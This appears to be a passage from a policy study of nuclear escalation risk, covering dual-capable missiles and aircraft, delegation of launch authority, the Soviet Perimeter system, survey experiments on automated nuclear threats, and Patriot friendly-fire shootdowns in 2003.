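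Even after a missile is launched, the defender cannot tell whether its warhead is nuclear. Satellites detect the heat of the rocket motor and radars track the missile's path, but neither can identify the warhead. Knowing what share of the missiles are nuclear does not help much either. If 100 of China's 550 DF-26s carried nuclear warheads and China chose missiles at random, a single launch would have an 18 per cent chance of being nuclear, and a salvo of ten would have an 87 per cent chance of including at least one nuclear warhead. But China would choose deliberately, so in a war that it wanted to keep conventional the real figure might be close to zero. The defender has to estimate it from China's intentions, which are themselves uncertain.

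The pressure this creates depends on what the defender would lose by waiting for the missile to land. The United States would lose little of its ability to retaliate, because no plausible salvo of DF-26s could destroy its submarines at sea. Waiting would be riskier for India and Pakistan, because their missiles would need only minutes to reach many targets and their arsenals are much smaller, at about 190 and 170 warheads.

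Russia's missile use in Ukraine has been a partial test of in-flight ambiguity. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that Russia has fired dual-capable weapons such as the Kalibr cruise missile throughout the war. In November 2024 it also used the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range missile that can carry at least six re-entry vehicles. The Pentagon said that Moscow had notified Washington shortly before that launch. Such a notice reduces the ambiguity if the recipient believes it, but states do not notify everyone who might be alarmed. Before testing an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in September 2024, China notified the United States and France but not Japan or the Philippines.

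### Precautions that look like preparations

A government that fears an attack on its air bases will move its aircraft. If NATO spread its F-35As over several airfields, it would be harder for one salvo to destroy them all. But Russian observers would see nuclear-capable aircraft leaving their known bases during a crisis. If ground crews also took nuclear bombs out of their vaults in case the president called for them, the precaution would look still more like preparation for a nuclear strike.

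NATO rehearses parts of this every year in an exercise called Steadfast Noon. Antena 3's *NATO începe manevrele nucleare anuale Steadfast Noon în Italia. Participă si România* (2026), a Romanian news report, cites military experts who believe that crews practise moving bombs from underground stores and fitting them to aircraft, using dummy bombs. NATO tries to make the exercise look routine. The Brussels Times' *NATO launches nuclear deterrence drill as tensions rise globally* (2026) reported NATO's advance notice that the exercise would start on 13 October, involve no live weapons and target no country. In a real crisis, NATO would have strong reasons not to announce where it was sending its aircraft.

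The DF-26 presents a similar problem, because its launchers have to leave their garrisons both to fire and to hide. Moving warheads out of storage would be a more specific sign of nuclear preparations. Special units look after the warheads and would help send them to the brigades by road and rail, so a rival that spotted such a convoy would have good evidence that China was preparing nuclear forces. It still would not know whether China meant to use the warheads or to keep its ability to retaliate. China also intends such preparations partly as a signal, which makes them harder to interpret. In an April 2026 report to a Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, the government said that under nuclear threat it would raise its alert level to prepare a counterstrike and thereby deter the enemy.

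Even in peacetime, outsiders struggle to interpret such evidence. The Federation of American Scientists found from satellite images that work on a security fence around ten aircraft shelters at Lakenheath had begun as early as February 2025. Analysts have had well over a year to study the base, but Kristensen and Korda still list Britain only as a possible location for American bombs. In a crisis, leaders might have an hour to interpret evidence such as a line of trucks.

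Each side's precautions can also prompt the other's. If Russia moved its missiles because NATO had dispersed its aircraft, the move would seem to confirm NATO's original fear. This is Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, triggered by military movements instead of a faulty radar. During 2025, Russia dispersed many of its strategic bombers while Ukrainian drones were attacking its airfields. Russia was likely protecting the bombers from drones, but a government expecting nuclear war would disperse its bombers too.

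### Reasons to doubt the danger

For *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019), Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel studied Chinese-language sources and interviewed Chinese strategists. They found that the strategists doubted anyone could control a nuclear war once it began. On this view, Chinese leaders would avoid even limited nuclear use. Chinese military doctrine called only for nuclear retaliation, and China had no tactical nuclear weapons. It could instead put pressure on an opponent with cyber operations, attacks on satellites and conventional missiles.

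This is a serious objection to Talmadge's argument, because limited nuclear use is the least bad choice only for leaders who expect it to stay limited. But Cunningham and Fravel also warned that Chinese confidence that a conventional war would stay conventional could keep leaders from noticing the risk of escalation. Americans worried more about stumbling into nuclear war but had more faith that they could keep one limited, so a war between the two countries could combine Chinese overconfidence about avoiding nuclear use with American overconfidence about limiting it.

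China's forces have changed since then, with mixed implications for escalation risk. The Pentagon believes China is probably pursuing weapons with yields below 10 kilotons and considers the DF-26 well suited to carry them. Such weapons would weaken the point about tactical weapons. But China's stockpile has grown from fewer than 300 warheads when Talmadge wrote to about 620, and its three new fields of missile silos lie beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles. An American campaign against the DF-26 would therefore threaten a smaller share of China's ability to retaliate, and Kristensen and colleagues suggest that a larger arsenal could make Chinese leaders less likely to overreact.

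Observers can also easily read too much into the build-up. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) finds that some American officials have made worst-case assumptions, including that China has abandoned its no-first-use policy, and concludes that these are possible but not necessarily the most likely. Liang's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (2026) reports that China restated the policy in November 2025, but a government can break such a promise quickly. Storing warheads separately is better evidence of restraint, because reversing that practice takes work that others may see.

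Other sceptics hold that ambiguity prevents attacks, because an enemy that cannot tell which launchers are nuclear may leave all of them alone. Cunningham and Fravel's earlier article, *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015), describes how China leaves some doubt about whether its no-first-use policy would hold after a conventional attack on its nuclear forces, which may discourage such an attack. Schelling made the general argument in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a threat can deter even if it "leaves something to chance".

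The argument that ambiguity about its warhead protects the DF-26 is plausible before a war but weaker during one. China would need American commanders to spare launchers that were destroying their runways, and that restraint would become harder as the missile did more damage with conventional warheads.

The sceptics' best evidence comes from recent wars. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions, and both sides kept the conflict conventional. Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia in 2024 and several nuclear-capable bombers in 2025. The *Introduction* to a Texas National Security Review roundtable on emerging technologies notes that advanced weapons and deep strikes in Ukraine have so far not contributed to nuclear escalation. Freedman (2025) observes in *Europe's Nuclear Deterrent* that Russia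 has been far more restrained in practice than in rhetoric, and has sought non-nuclear ways to respond when others crossed its supposed red lines.

These cases show that a conventional attack on a nuclear-capable force does not always lead to nuclear war, but they were less severe than what Posen and Talmadge described. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to think a drone attack would be followed by a Ukrainian nuclear strike. Russia lost about a tenth of its strategic bombers and kept its submarines and land-based missiles. India and Pakistan stopped fighting after four days, and Kristensen and Korda write that both took deliberate steps to limit the risk. No nuclear power has yet spent weeks of a war hunting another's dual-capable missiles.

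### Short-range nuclear weapons near a front

The Nasr, a Pakistani missile with a range of 60 to 70 kilometres, is more exposed than the DF-26 or NATO's fighters. Pakistan first tested it in 2011 to counter Cold Start, an Indian concept for seizing territory with an armoured attack before Pakistan could fully respond. Because of the missile's short range, the launcher has to operate close to the army it is meant to stop. Indian troops could overrun it, aircraft could find it and jamming could cut its crew off from their superiors. Pakistan's leaders would have to order its use early, risk losing it or let someone near the front decide.

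The *Introduction* lists delegation to commanders in the field as one way states might respond to new threats against their nuclear forces. Eisenhower's instructions followed the same logic in letting American commanders overseas act alone if they would lose their command by consulting Washington. This logic gives governments a reason to delegate, but it doesn't show that a particular government has done so.

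According to public accounts, Pakistan's National Command Authority, a group of political and military leaders headed by the prime minister, decides on nuclear use. The Strategic Plans Division, a military body, manages the weapons on its behalf. Officials have repeatedly said that control is centralised, including for the Nasr. No published order permits a field commander to fire a Nasr without the Authority's approval.

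The claim that Pakistan would delegate in a war is an inference. Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier formerly of the Strategic Plans Division, argued in *Challenges to Nuclear Stability in South Asia* (2003) that partial delegation would be an operational necessity because both dispersed forces and the central command would be vulnerable. His background gives the argument weight, but he was analyzing what Pakistan would need, not describing its orders, and he wrote eight years before the first Nasr test. Vipin Narang's *Posturing for Peace?* (2010) similarly argued that a threat of early nuclear use is credible only if the military can ready the weapons quickly, which strains central control. Pakistan could also prepare a delegation order and keep it in a safe, and outsiders would probably not know.

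The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 did not settle the question. Pakistan's military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, but the defence minister then denied that one had taken place. Pakistan built the Nasr missile to counter an Indian ground advance into its territory, which did not happen.

Better evidence about battlefield weapons comes from Cuba in 1962, where Soviet troops had short-range Luna missiles with nuclear warheads. In September, officers in Moscow drafted an order that would have let General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander on the island, use them against an American landing if he could not reach Moscow. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, did not sign it. On 27 October, at the height of the crisis, Moscow rejected delegation and expressly forbade Pliyev to use nuclear weapons without its approval.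 This ban depended on Pliyev's obedience and a working link to Moscow, and an American invasion would have severely strained both.

### Vulnerability, ambiguity, visible preparation and recall

The three forces differ in how strongly they combine the properties that produce pressure to act early.

| Force | Vulnerability | Ambiguity | Visible preparation | Recall after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
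| NATO's fighters | High on the ground, at fixed and well-known bases | The same aircraft fly both missions | Crews load bombs or disperse aircraft | Possible until the pilot releases the bomb |
| DF-26 | Lower while launchers stay hidden | Nuclear and conventional missiles may look alike | Launchers leave garrison and warheads leave storage | No known means |
| Nasr | High near the front, including to ground troops | An enemy may not know whether warheads have arrived | Launchers move towards the border | No known means |

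Vulnerability matters most, because leaders whose forces would survive an attack have time to find out what a missile was carrying or why a convoy was moving. Ambiguity and visible preparation then cause alarm without forcing a quick decision. If the force may be destroyed within hours, the same uncertainty becomes a reason to act, and to let a commander act if contact with the capital is lost.

What a government can do in those hours depends partly on whether it can recall its weapons. Aircraft can take off to escape an attack and return if the warning proves false, so a commander can save them without committing his country to nuclear war. This works only while the fuel lasts and the radio link holds, and the other side's radar operators will see nuclear-capable aircraft in the air. A ballistic missile can be hidden from attack, but no nuclear-armed state has acknowledged being able to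 recall one after launch. Permission to fire the Nasr, which has to stay near the front to be useful, can be revoked only before launch, when the crew may already be out of contact.

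## Automated nuclear retaliation and tests of automated threats

Soviet leaders feared, as Eisenhower had when he authorised his commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, that a surprise attack on the capital could kill everyone entitled to order a reply. One of their responses was Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, a system that would pass launch authority to officers in a bunker if nuclear explosions hit the Soviet Union and the leadership fell silent. Such a system can calm a crisis, because leaders who are sure of retaliation have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. But a government could also automate its weapons to frighten an opponent into giving way, and experiments with British voters and politicians suggest that this might sometimes work.

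### How Perimeter worked

Horowitz and colleagues describe the sequence, drawing mainly on interviews with former Soviet officers:

1. In a crisis, someone in authority would switch the system on.
2. A network of sensors would monitor Soviet territory for the light, radiation, ground tremors and air pressure of a nuclear explosion.
3. If the sensors detected one, the system would check for communications with the General Staff, the military high command.
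4. If no order to halt arrived within a set time, somewhere between fifteen minutes and an hour, the system would transfer launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker.
5. Those officers would launch communication rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to missiles in hardened silos.

On this account, Perimeter could determine who was allowed to launch, but a person still had to carry out the launch. Its trigger condition was also stricter than the one in the American instructions drafted for the Atlantic commander, who could infer an attack from lost communications alone, whereas Perimeter required separate evidence of a nuclear explosion.

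Other accounts differ on important details. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe a simpler check, in which the system treated a dead link as sufficient evidence that the leaders were dead. If the system instead proceeded unless ordered to halt, leaders who were alive but undecided might have lost control by saying nothing. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) writes that the system itself would fire the communication rockets after transferring authority, which makes it less clear whether an officer could have stopped the launch order from going out.

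Former Soviet officials also disagree about whether Perimeter ever entered service. Andrian Danilevich and Viktor Surikov told interviewers in the early 1990s that the Soviet Union had investigated and perhaps developed such a system but never deployed it. Varfolomei Korobushin and Vitalii Kataev said it was active, though they were vague about how much of it was automatic. Horowitz and colleagues note that the denials may refer only to a fully automatic version. If so, all four men could be right, and the Soviet Union would have had a semi-automatic system that left the final step to people. Schwartz and Horowitz treat Perimeter's existence as settled and add that some form of it may still be active.

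### Why assured retaliation lets leaders wait

The Soviet Union did not tell the United States about Perimeter, so the system could do little to deter an American attack. According to former Soviet officers cited by Horowitz and colleagues, its purpose was to relieve the pressure on Soviet leaders. Normally, a leader who heard that missiles were on their way would have to either launch on warning, before they landed, or risk losing any chance to retaliate. With Perimeter switched on, he could wait to see whether anything exploded, because the officers in the bunker could still retaliate if he died.

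Perimeter raised the share of the capability that would remain after waiting, which is w in the threshold formula. If a mistaken strike would do ten times as much harm as the full capability could prevent, raising w from 0.2 to 0.9 raises the threshold from 93 to 99 per cent. Leaders who thought an alarm 95 per cent likely to be real would then wait instead of firing.

This benefit has limits. Perimeter protected the launch order but not the missiles, so it could not help if an attack destroyed the silos. Leaders also had to trust it and switch it on in time. Once it was on, a nuclear accident on Soviet soil during a communications failure could have met both conditions for transferring authority. Horowitz and colleagues warn that dead-hand systems can worsen the consequences of an accident because there are fewer steps between the first error and a launch.

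The United States automated a narrower part of the process. From 1968, Strategic Air Command had a control system that could keep transmitting a launch order if an attack destroyed the command centres after someone had sent it. The system did nothing if the attack came before the order, which was the case Perimeter covered.

### Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported with its highest level of confidence that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, was responsible for alerting the leadership to an attack. He later said that he "had a funny feeling in my gut" and put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. He told his superiors, correctly, that the system had malfunctioned.

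Petrov's doubt rested on knowledge that the warning system did not have. Five missiles could not have disarmed the Soviet Union, and a person could notice how strange it would be to start a nuclear war that way. Software that only detects launches would not flag a small number as suspicious unless its designers had anticipated that case. The satellite had detected only a flash, which the software reported to Petrov as a missile strike. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a display reading "flash" would have made the uncertainty easier to see.

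The Petrov case is weaker evidence about what would have happened without him. He could report an attack but had no authority to launch, so leaders who received his report could still have waited. He also thought there was as much as a one in two chance that he was wrong, and another officer might have passed the alarm on. People tend to trust usually reliable machines even against other evidence, a tendency known as automation bias.

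People can also make a machine's errors worse. The Soviet intelligence service, the KGB, developed a computer program called VRYAN to compare Soviet and American power and determine when the Soviet Union would need to strike first. The many intelligence officers who supplied its information tended to send reports that fitted their leaders' belief that the United States was seeking the ability to win with a first strike. VRYAN's assessments then reinforced that belief, and in late 1983 Moscow allegedly raised the readiness of some forces during a NATO exercise. A human check helps most when the person has independent grounds for doubt and can safely act on them.

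Oko's false alarm would not by itself have triggered Perimeter, which required explosions on the ground. It could have triggered a system that launched on satellite warning alone. The trigger condition matters as much as the presence of a human, because an explosion on the ground is much harder to misidentify than a flash seen from orbit.

### Automation as a commitment device

Perimeter was meant to guarantee retaliation for a nuclear attack. Automation could also support a threat to use nuclear weapons first. Such threats are hard to believe when the other side can retaliate, because carrying them out would be suicidal. A leader can try to make such a threat believable with a commitment device, an arrangement that removes the leader's later choice about whether to follow through.

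The standard illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that an automated launch system could have the same effect. A computer takes the consequences of nuclear war into account only if someone programs it to, while an officer with delegated authority would still have to choose to launch. But people must build and activate the automated system, and may be able to override it, so automation reduces human choice without eliminating it.

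The properties that would make this threat convincing would also make the system dangerous. If a leader can revoke the machine's authority with one message, his opponent can expect him to send it at the last moment. A reliable human veto weakens the threat for the same reason. A state that only wants assured retaliation gives up little by keeping a way to stop a mistaken launch, but a state using automation to make an opponent back down has a reason to leave it out.

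The opponent must also know about the system and believe in it. Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation is in software, which is hard to demonstrate before a crisis. A leader who automated his forces but could not prove it would be like a driver who had torn out his steering wheel but could not show the other driver. He could no longer swerve, but he would not have persuaded the other driver to. If both sides automated their forces, neither could back down.

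### Experiments on British voters and politicians

No state is known to have made an automated nuclear threat in a crisis, so Schwartz and Horowitz used survey experiments to test the effects of such threats. They registered six hypotheses before collecting data. They expected automation to make a threat more believable and people more willing to back down. They also expected it to make Russia seem more threatening, raise support for military spending, reduce support for nuclear disarmament and increase fear of an accidental nuclear attack.

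In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia is still under Vladimir Putin and has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to help defend. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version he keeps the decision for himself, while in the other, Russian AI systems will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed Putin's order, and in the automated version they have also confirmed that the system is on. Schwartz and Horowitz chose Russia partly because it has not joined the other large nuclear powers in pledging to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

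Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line. They also said how strongly they would support or oppose Britain helping to cross it. Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times, twice with members of the public and once with members of parliament (MPs).

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
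| Number of people | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Design | Different people saw each version | The same, with milder wording | Each MP saw both versions, in random order |
| Perceived chance of Russian nuclear use | 12.3 points higher with automation (p < .001) | Higher with automation | About 39% in both versions |
| Support for crossing the red line | Lower with automation (p < .05) | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower with automation (p ≈ .02) |
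| Perceived risk of accidental nuclear use | More than 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if automation had no effect. The milder February 2024 wording left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Because a real system might include an override, this omission made the test harder, but it also made the contrast between the two versions less clear.

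The evidence is strongest on whether the public believed the threat. In the first sample, the result implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 20 points at its widest, and the effect held in the second sample. The evidence on backing down is less consistent. Automation nearly doubled the share of the first sample who strongly opposed crossing the red line, from 10.9 to 20 per cent, but between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing it, depending on the version. The effect was not statistically significant in the second sample.

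The first sample gave no significant support to the predictions about threat perception, military spending and disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that any explicit nuclear threat had already pushed these attitudes close to their limits. They did not ask MPs these questions.

The MPs' answers do not fit the theory well. The theory was that automation would make people back down by making the threat more believable, but MPs became more willing to back down without finding the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two plausible explanations, which the experiment did not test. MPs may have felt less sure how believable the threat was when a machine was involved, because nobody can bargain with a computer, and backed down to avoid the worst outcome. They may also have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would make a retreat easier to explain to voters.

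Nine points amounts to only about ten of the 117 MPs. If the p-value is two-sided, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 1 to 17 points. Schwartz and Horowitz tested three outcomes on the MPs, and strictly correcting for multiple tests would leave this result on the borderline of significance. They call the evidence from the three studies "somewhat inconsistent". In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), an article for a wider audience, they describe the changes in attitude as "meaningful but modest".

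Automating a nuclear threat might change few decisions even if it makes the threat more believable, because it matters only to people who were already close to changing their minds. Someone who thinks a nuclear strike would be twice as bad as abandoning Estonia should back down once the chance of a strike passes 50 per cent. For someone who thinks it would be ten times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent. Raising the perceived chance from 40 to 52 per cent changes the first person's decision, but the second person would already have backed down at 40 per cent.

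### What a survey cannot show

The scenario told respondents that intelligence agencies had confirmed the automated threat, which removed one of the main obstacles such a threat would face. In a real crisis, those agencies might disagree or have nothing to report. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that a state would be very unlikely to share its source code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. If automated threats work, states also have a reason to falsely claim that they have such a system. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a threat can work without being certain, and that leaders caught bluffing would be less likely to be believed the next time. But their experiments did not vary how sure respondents were that the system existed, so they cannot show how much smaller the effect would be if respondents had doubts.

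A prime minister would also decide under conditions that a questionnaire cannot reproduce. She would hear from military advisers and allies, might have only minutes, and would know that a mistake could kill millions. She could send Putin a private message or look for a way to help Estonia without using missiles or aircraft. MPs are closer to such decisions than the public, but few are experts on nuclear weapons and most would have no part in the decision.

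Small changes in a scenario can also shift people's answers. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans. People opposed to nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as the projected number of American military deaths rose. British respondents might have answered differently if the scenario had described Estonian casualties or British troops under fire.

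Public opinion still matters because leaders pay attention to it. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment in which public support made British parliamentarians and British and American government employees more willing to endorse nuclear first use against a country without nuclear weapons. A government facing an automated threat might therefore find it easier to back down if voters were frightened. Schwartz and Horowitz also cite a review of 162 paired experiments in which politicians and other elites generally responded as the public did, although other studies have found large gaps between elite and public support for using nuclear weapons.

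The experiments reveal most about the country receiving the threat. They do not show whether a Russian leader would give up control or whether his system would launch by mistake. The scenario's trigger is worrying because a machine that launches when early-warning systems detect strike aircraft could start a nuclear war over a training flight or a faulty radar. Petrov caught this kind of error, but in the scenario no one checks the warning before the system launches.

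### Which states are likeliest to automate

Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, returns in his 2026 article to the argument that states are more likely to automate dangerously if they lack confidence in their ability to retaliate. Such a state may accept a higher risk of accidents to make retaliation faster or more certain. Horowitz names North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, as countries that might be tempted to do this. He also suggests that Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers could reflect a belief that its conventional forces are inferior to those of the United States.

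China offers some evidence of the attitude Horowitz describes. He and his colleagues cite 2018 research that found Chinese officials worried more about missing a real attack than about reacting to a false one, and that China was investing in AI partly to detect attacks sooner. American officials worried more about false alarms. If Horowitz is right, the growth of China's arsenal since then should have made China less willing to accept false alarms, though this is hard to check from outside.

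Horowitz adds that conventional war could create the same pressure. AI may speed up fighting so much that leaders fear losing before they can make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. They might then adopt launch on warning or delegate authority in advance, even if no AI system has any role in their nuclear forces. Other fast weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, could have a similar effect. Horowitz thinks AI is different because leaders may also be overconfident in it and let it make judgements that they should make themselves.

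Horowitz acknowledges arguments against his view. Military planners already prepare for conventional defeat, leaders dislike giving up control, and armed forces want weapons that work. Faster detection could also give leaders more time. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms-control official, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that even a few extra minutes could help a president decide whether to attack or ride out an incoming strike. Horowitz concedes that AI is too new to nuclear forces for evidence to settle the question. He expects the risk to be greatest early on, when people trust a new system more than its performance justifies.

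Horowitz suggests that authoritarian rulers who fear disloyal soldiers might have another reason to automate, since software cannot refuse an order. They would gain control over their own forces but might lose officers like Petrov, who doubted a computer's warning, though he did not refuse an order.

If confidence matters as much as Horowitz believes, one state's use of AI can also lead another to automate its nuclear retaliation. If AI makes mobile missiles and submarines easier to track, their owner could doubt that enough of them would survive an attack. Horowitz thinks such tracking will remain difficult, because a launcher can move before a weapon reaches it and the sea is hard to monitor. But a government that merely fears being tracked has the same motive to automate, and its rival may be unable to convince it that the fear is mistaken.

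## Missile defences that can fire automatically

Perimeter was never used in a war, so nobody knows how often it would have made a mistake. The American Patriot system, which can fire at incoming missiles without a human order, has been used in combat. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The United States is now planning Golden Dome, a much larger defence of its own territory, whose operators are meant to choose how much to automate.

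### Patriot's two modes

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, several launchers and a control van with a small crew. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes its two modes. The computer tracks and classifies objects in both. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only after an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which puts the operator "on the loop".

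Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system built to stop Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly objects would have been flying there, and in a nuclear war commanders would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. The Army fielded it in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use automatic mode.

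That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage every step of an interception. The Army was pleased with Patriot, and Hawley thinks the system's apparent success made the Army complacent. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning against reliance on automatic mode, but he could not persuade the people developing the system and its training. Over the following decade, the Army gave Patriot crews less training and assigned less experienced soldiers to them.

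His main technical complaint is that once operators select automatic mode, they have few ways to influence an engagement short of stopping it.

### The Tornado

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry, Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The Patriot crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, an electronic signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. When no answer came, they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

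Several safeguards had already failed. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a Tornado starting its descent met them. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery had no codes loaded for a second, unencrypted type of IFF that every coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace.

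The RAF board estimated that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may cover different parts of the engagement. The board had the flight recorder, the wreckage and witness statements, so its estimate is probably the better guide to how long the crew had in total. The board also concluded that a short delay would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed.

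According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command similarly found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The soldiers had the authority to fire, but the condition for firing was a classification they had little means of checking.

### The F/A-18

Commanders responded to the Tornado's loss by having batteries keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This delay was supposed to give officers a second look at each target.

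On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying near Karbala, returning to their aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's summary of what followed. One Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile, and the air defence command centre accepted the report. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery. Each unit's report made the others more confident. The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, and Lieutenant Nathan White, one of the Navy pilots, was killed.

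Hawley gives a different account of the order. He writes that the officer in charge said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The officer either did not know which mode they were in or forgot under pressure. The two accounts are compatible if Central Command treated an order to get ready as an order to launch because it had that effect. Hawley's team read the reports of the official inquiries, so he had reason to know the details, but he is also openly sympathetic to the crews.

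There was no Iraqi missile. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference between radars. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that when Patriot radars positioned close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could create the false path of a ballistic missile, called a "ghost track". The interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its seeker and found the F/A-18.

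The standby procedure was a sensible precaution, but it moved the human decision from firing a missile to readying a launcher. An officer who was not thinking about the system's mode could ready a launcher without realising that this amounted to a decision to fire.

### What changed afterwards

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled when Patriot units could engage, barred them from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again in the campaign, but the restriction also made the system almost useless against ballistic missiles, which usually arrive before a crew can ask for permission. The coalition was lucky that Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles at targets Patriot was protecting.

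Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still kept this control. Crews also still have little time. In TWZ's *Largest Patriot Salvo in U.S. Military History Launched*, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes the defence of Al Udeid air base in Qatar against Iranian missiles in June 2025. Soldiers turned a key to give a young lieutenant in the control vehicle command of the Patriot missiles, and the crew expected to have about two minutes.

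The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists equipment changes, including satellite radios at battalion headquarters and better software for identifying objects and matching tracks from different radars. The Army also began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. The RAF's commander recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and fitting the Tornado with a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

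These measures did not solve the problem. When the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006, Hawley and his colleagues saw friendly-fire incidents much like those in Iraq. A decade later he wrote that such incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six airmen survived, according to U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Central Command did not identify the weapon or its operating mode in the announcement. The incident is evidence of the risk of friendly fire on crowded battlefields, but it may have had nothing to do with automation.

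### Automation bias

Hawley attributes the 2003 shootdowns mainly to automation bias, the excessive trust in machines that Petrov resisted in 1983. People stop watching closely because the machine is usually right, and they accept its recommendations without weighing other evidence.

The Army's practices encouraged both. Its Patriot units prized reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question, and their training consisted largely of rote drills. Operational tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. People are also poorly suited to the job, which Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's investigation, described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley came to believe that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic,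 whatever mode it is set to.

*Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on how the Army and Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, developed the software. They asked operators for feedback only near the end, when it was too late to change the basic design. On this view, even experienced crews would have struggled, because they had very little time to overrule the computer and very little information to go on.

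The Tornado case supports this objection. The crew's screen showed an incoming missile, the IFF challenge went unanswered and nobody on the radio told them otherwise. They had no contrary evidence to ignore. Automation bias is a better explanation for the Army sending them to war with so few ways to catch an error than for the crew's decision to fire. It fits the F/A-18 case somewhat better than the Tornado case, since an Army board decided that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley dismisses that judgement as hindsight.

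More human control would not have removed the risk entirely. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after several of its crew wrongly reported that the aircraft was descending. *Machine Failing* describes two possible reasons for the mistake. The ship's computer may have given the airliner's track number to another aircraft that was landing, or the crew may have misread the airliner's falling range as falling altitude. The crew decided to fire four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar, so they had far longer than the soldiers in Kuwait.

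### Why rare errors can outnumber real targets

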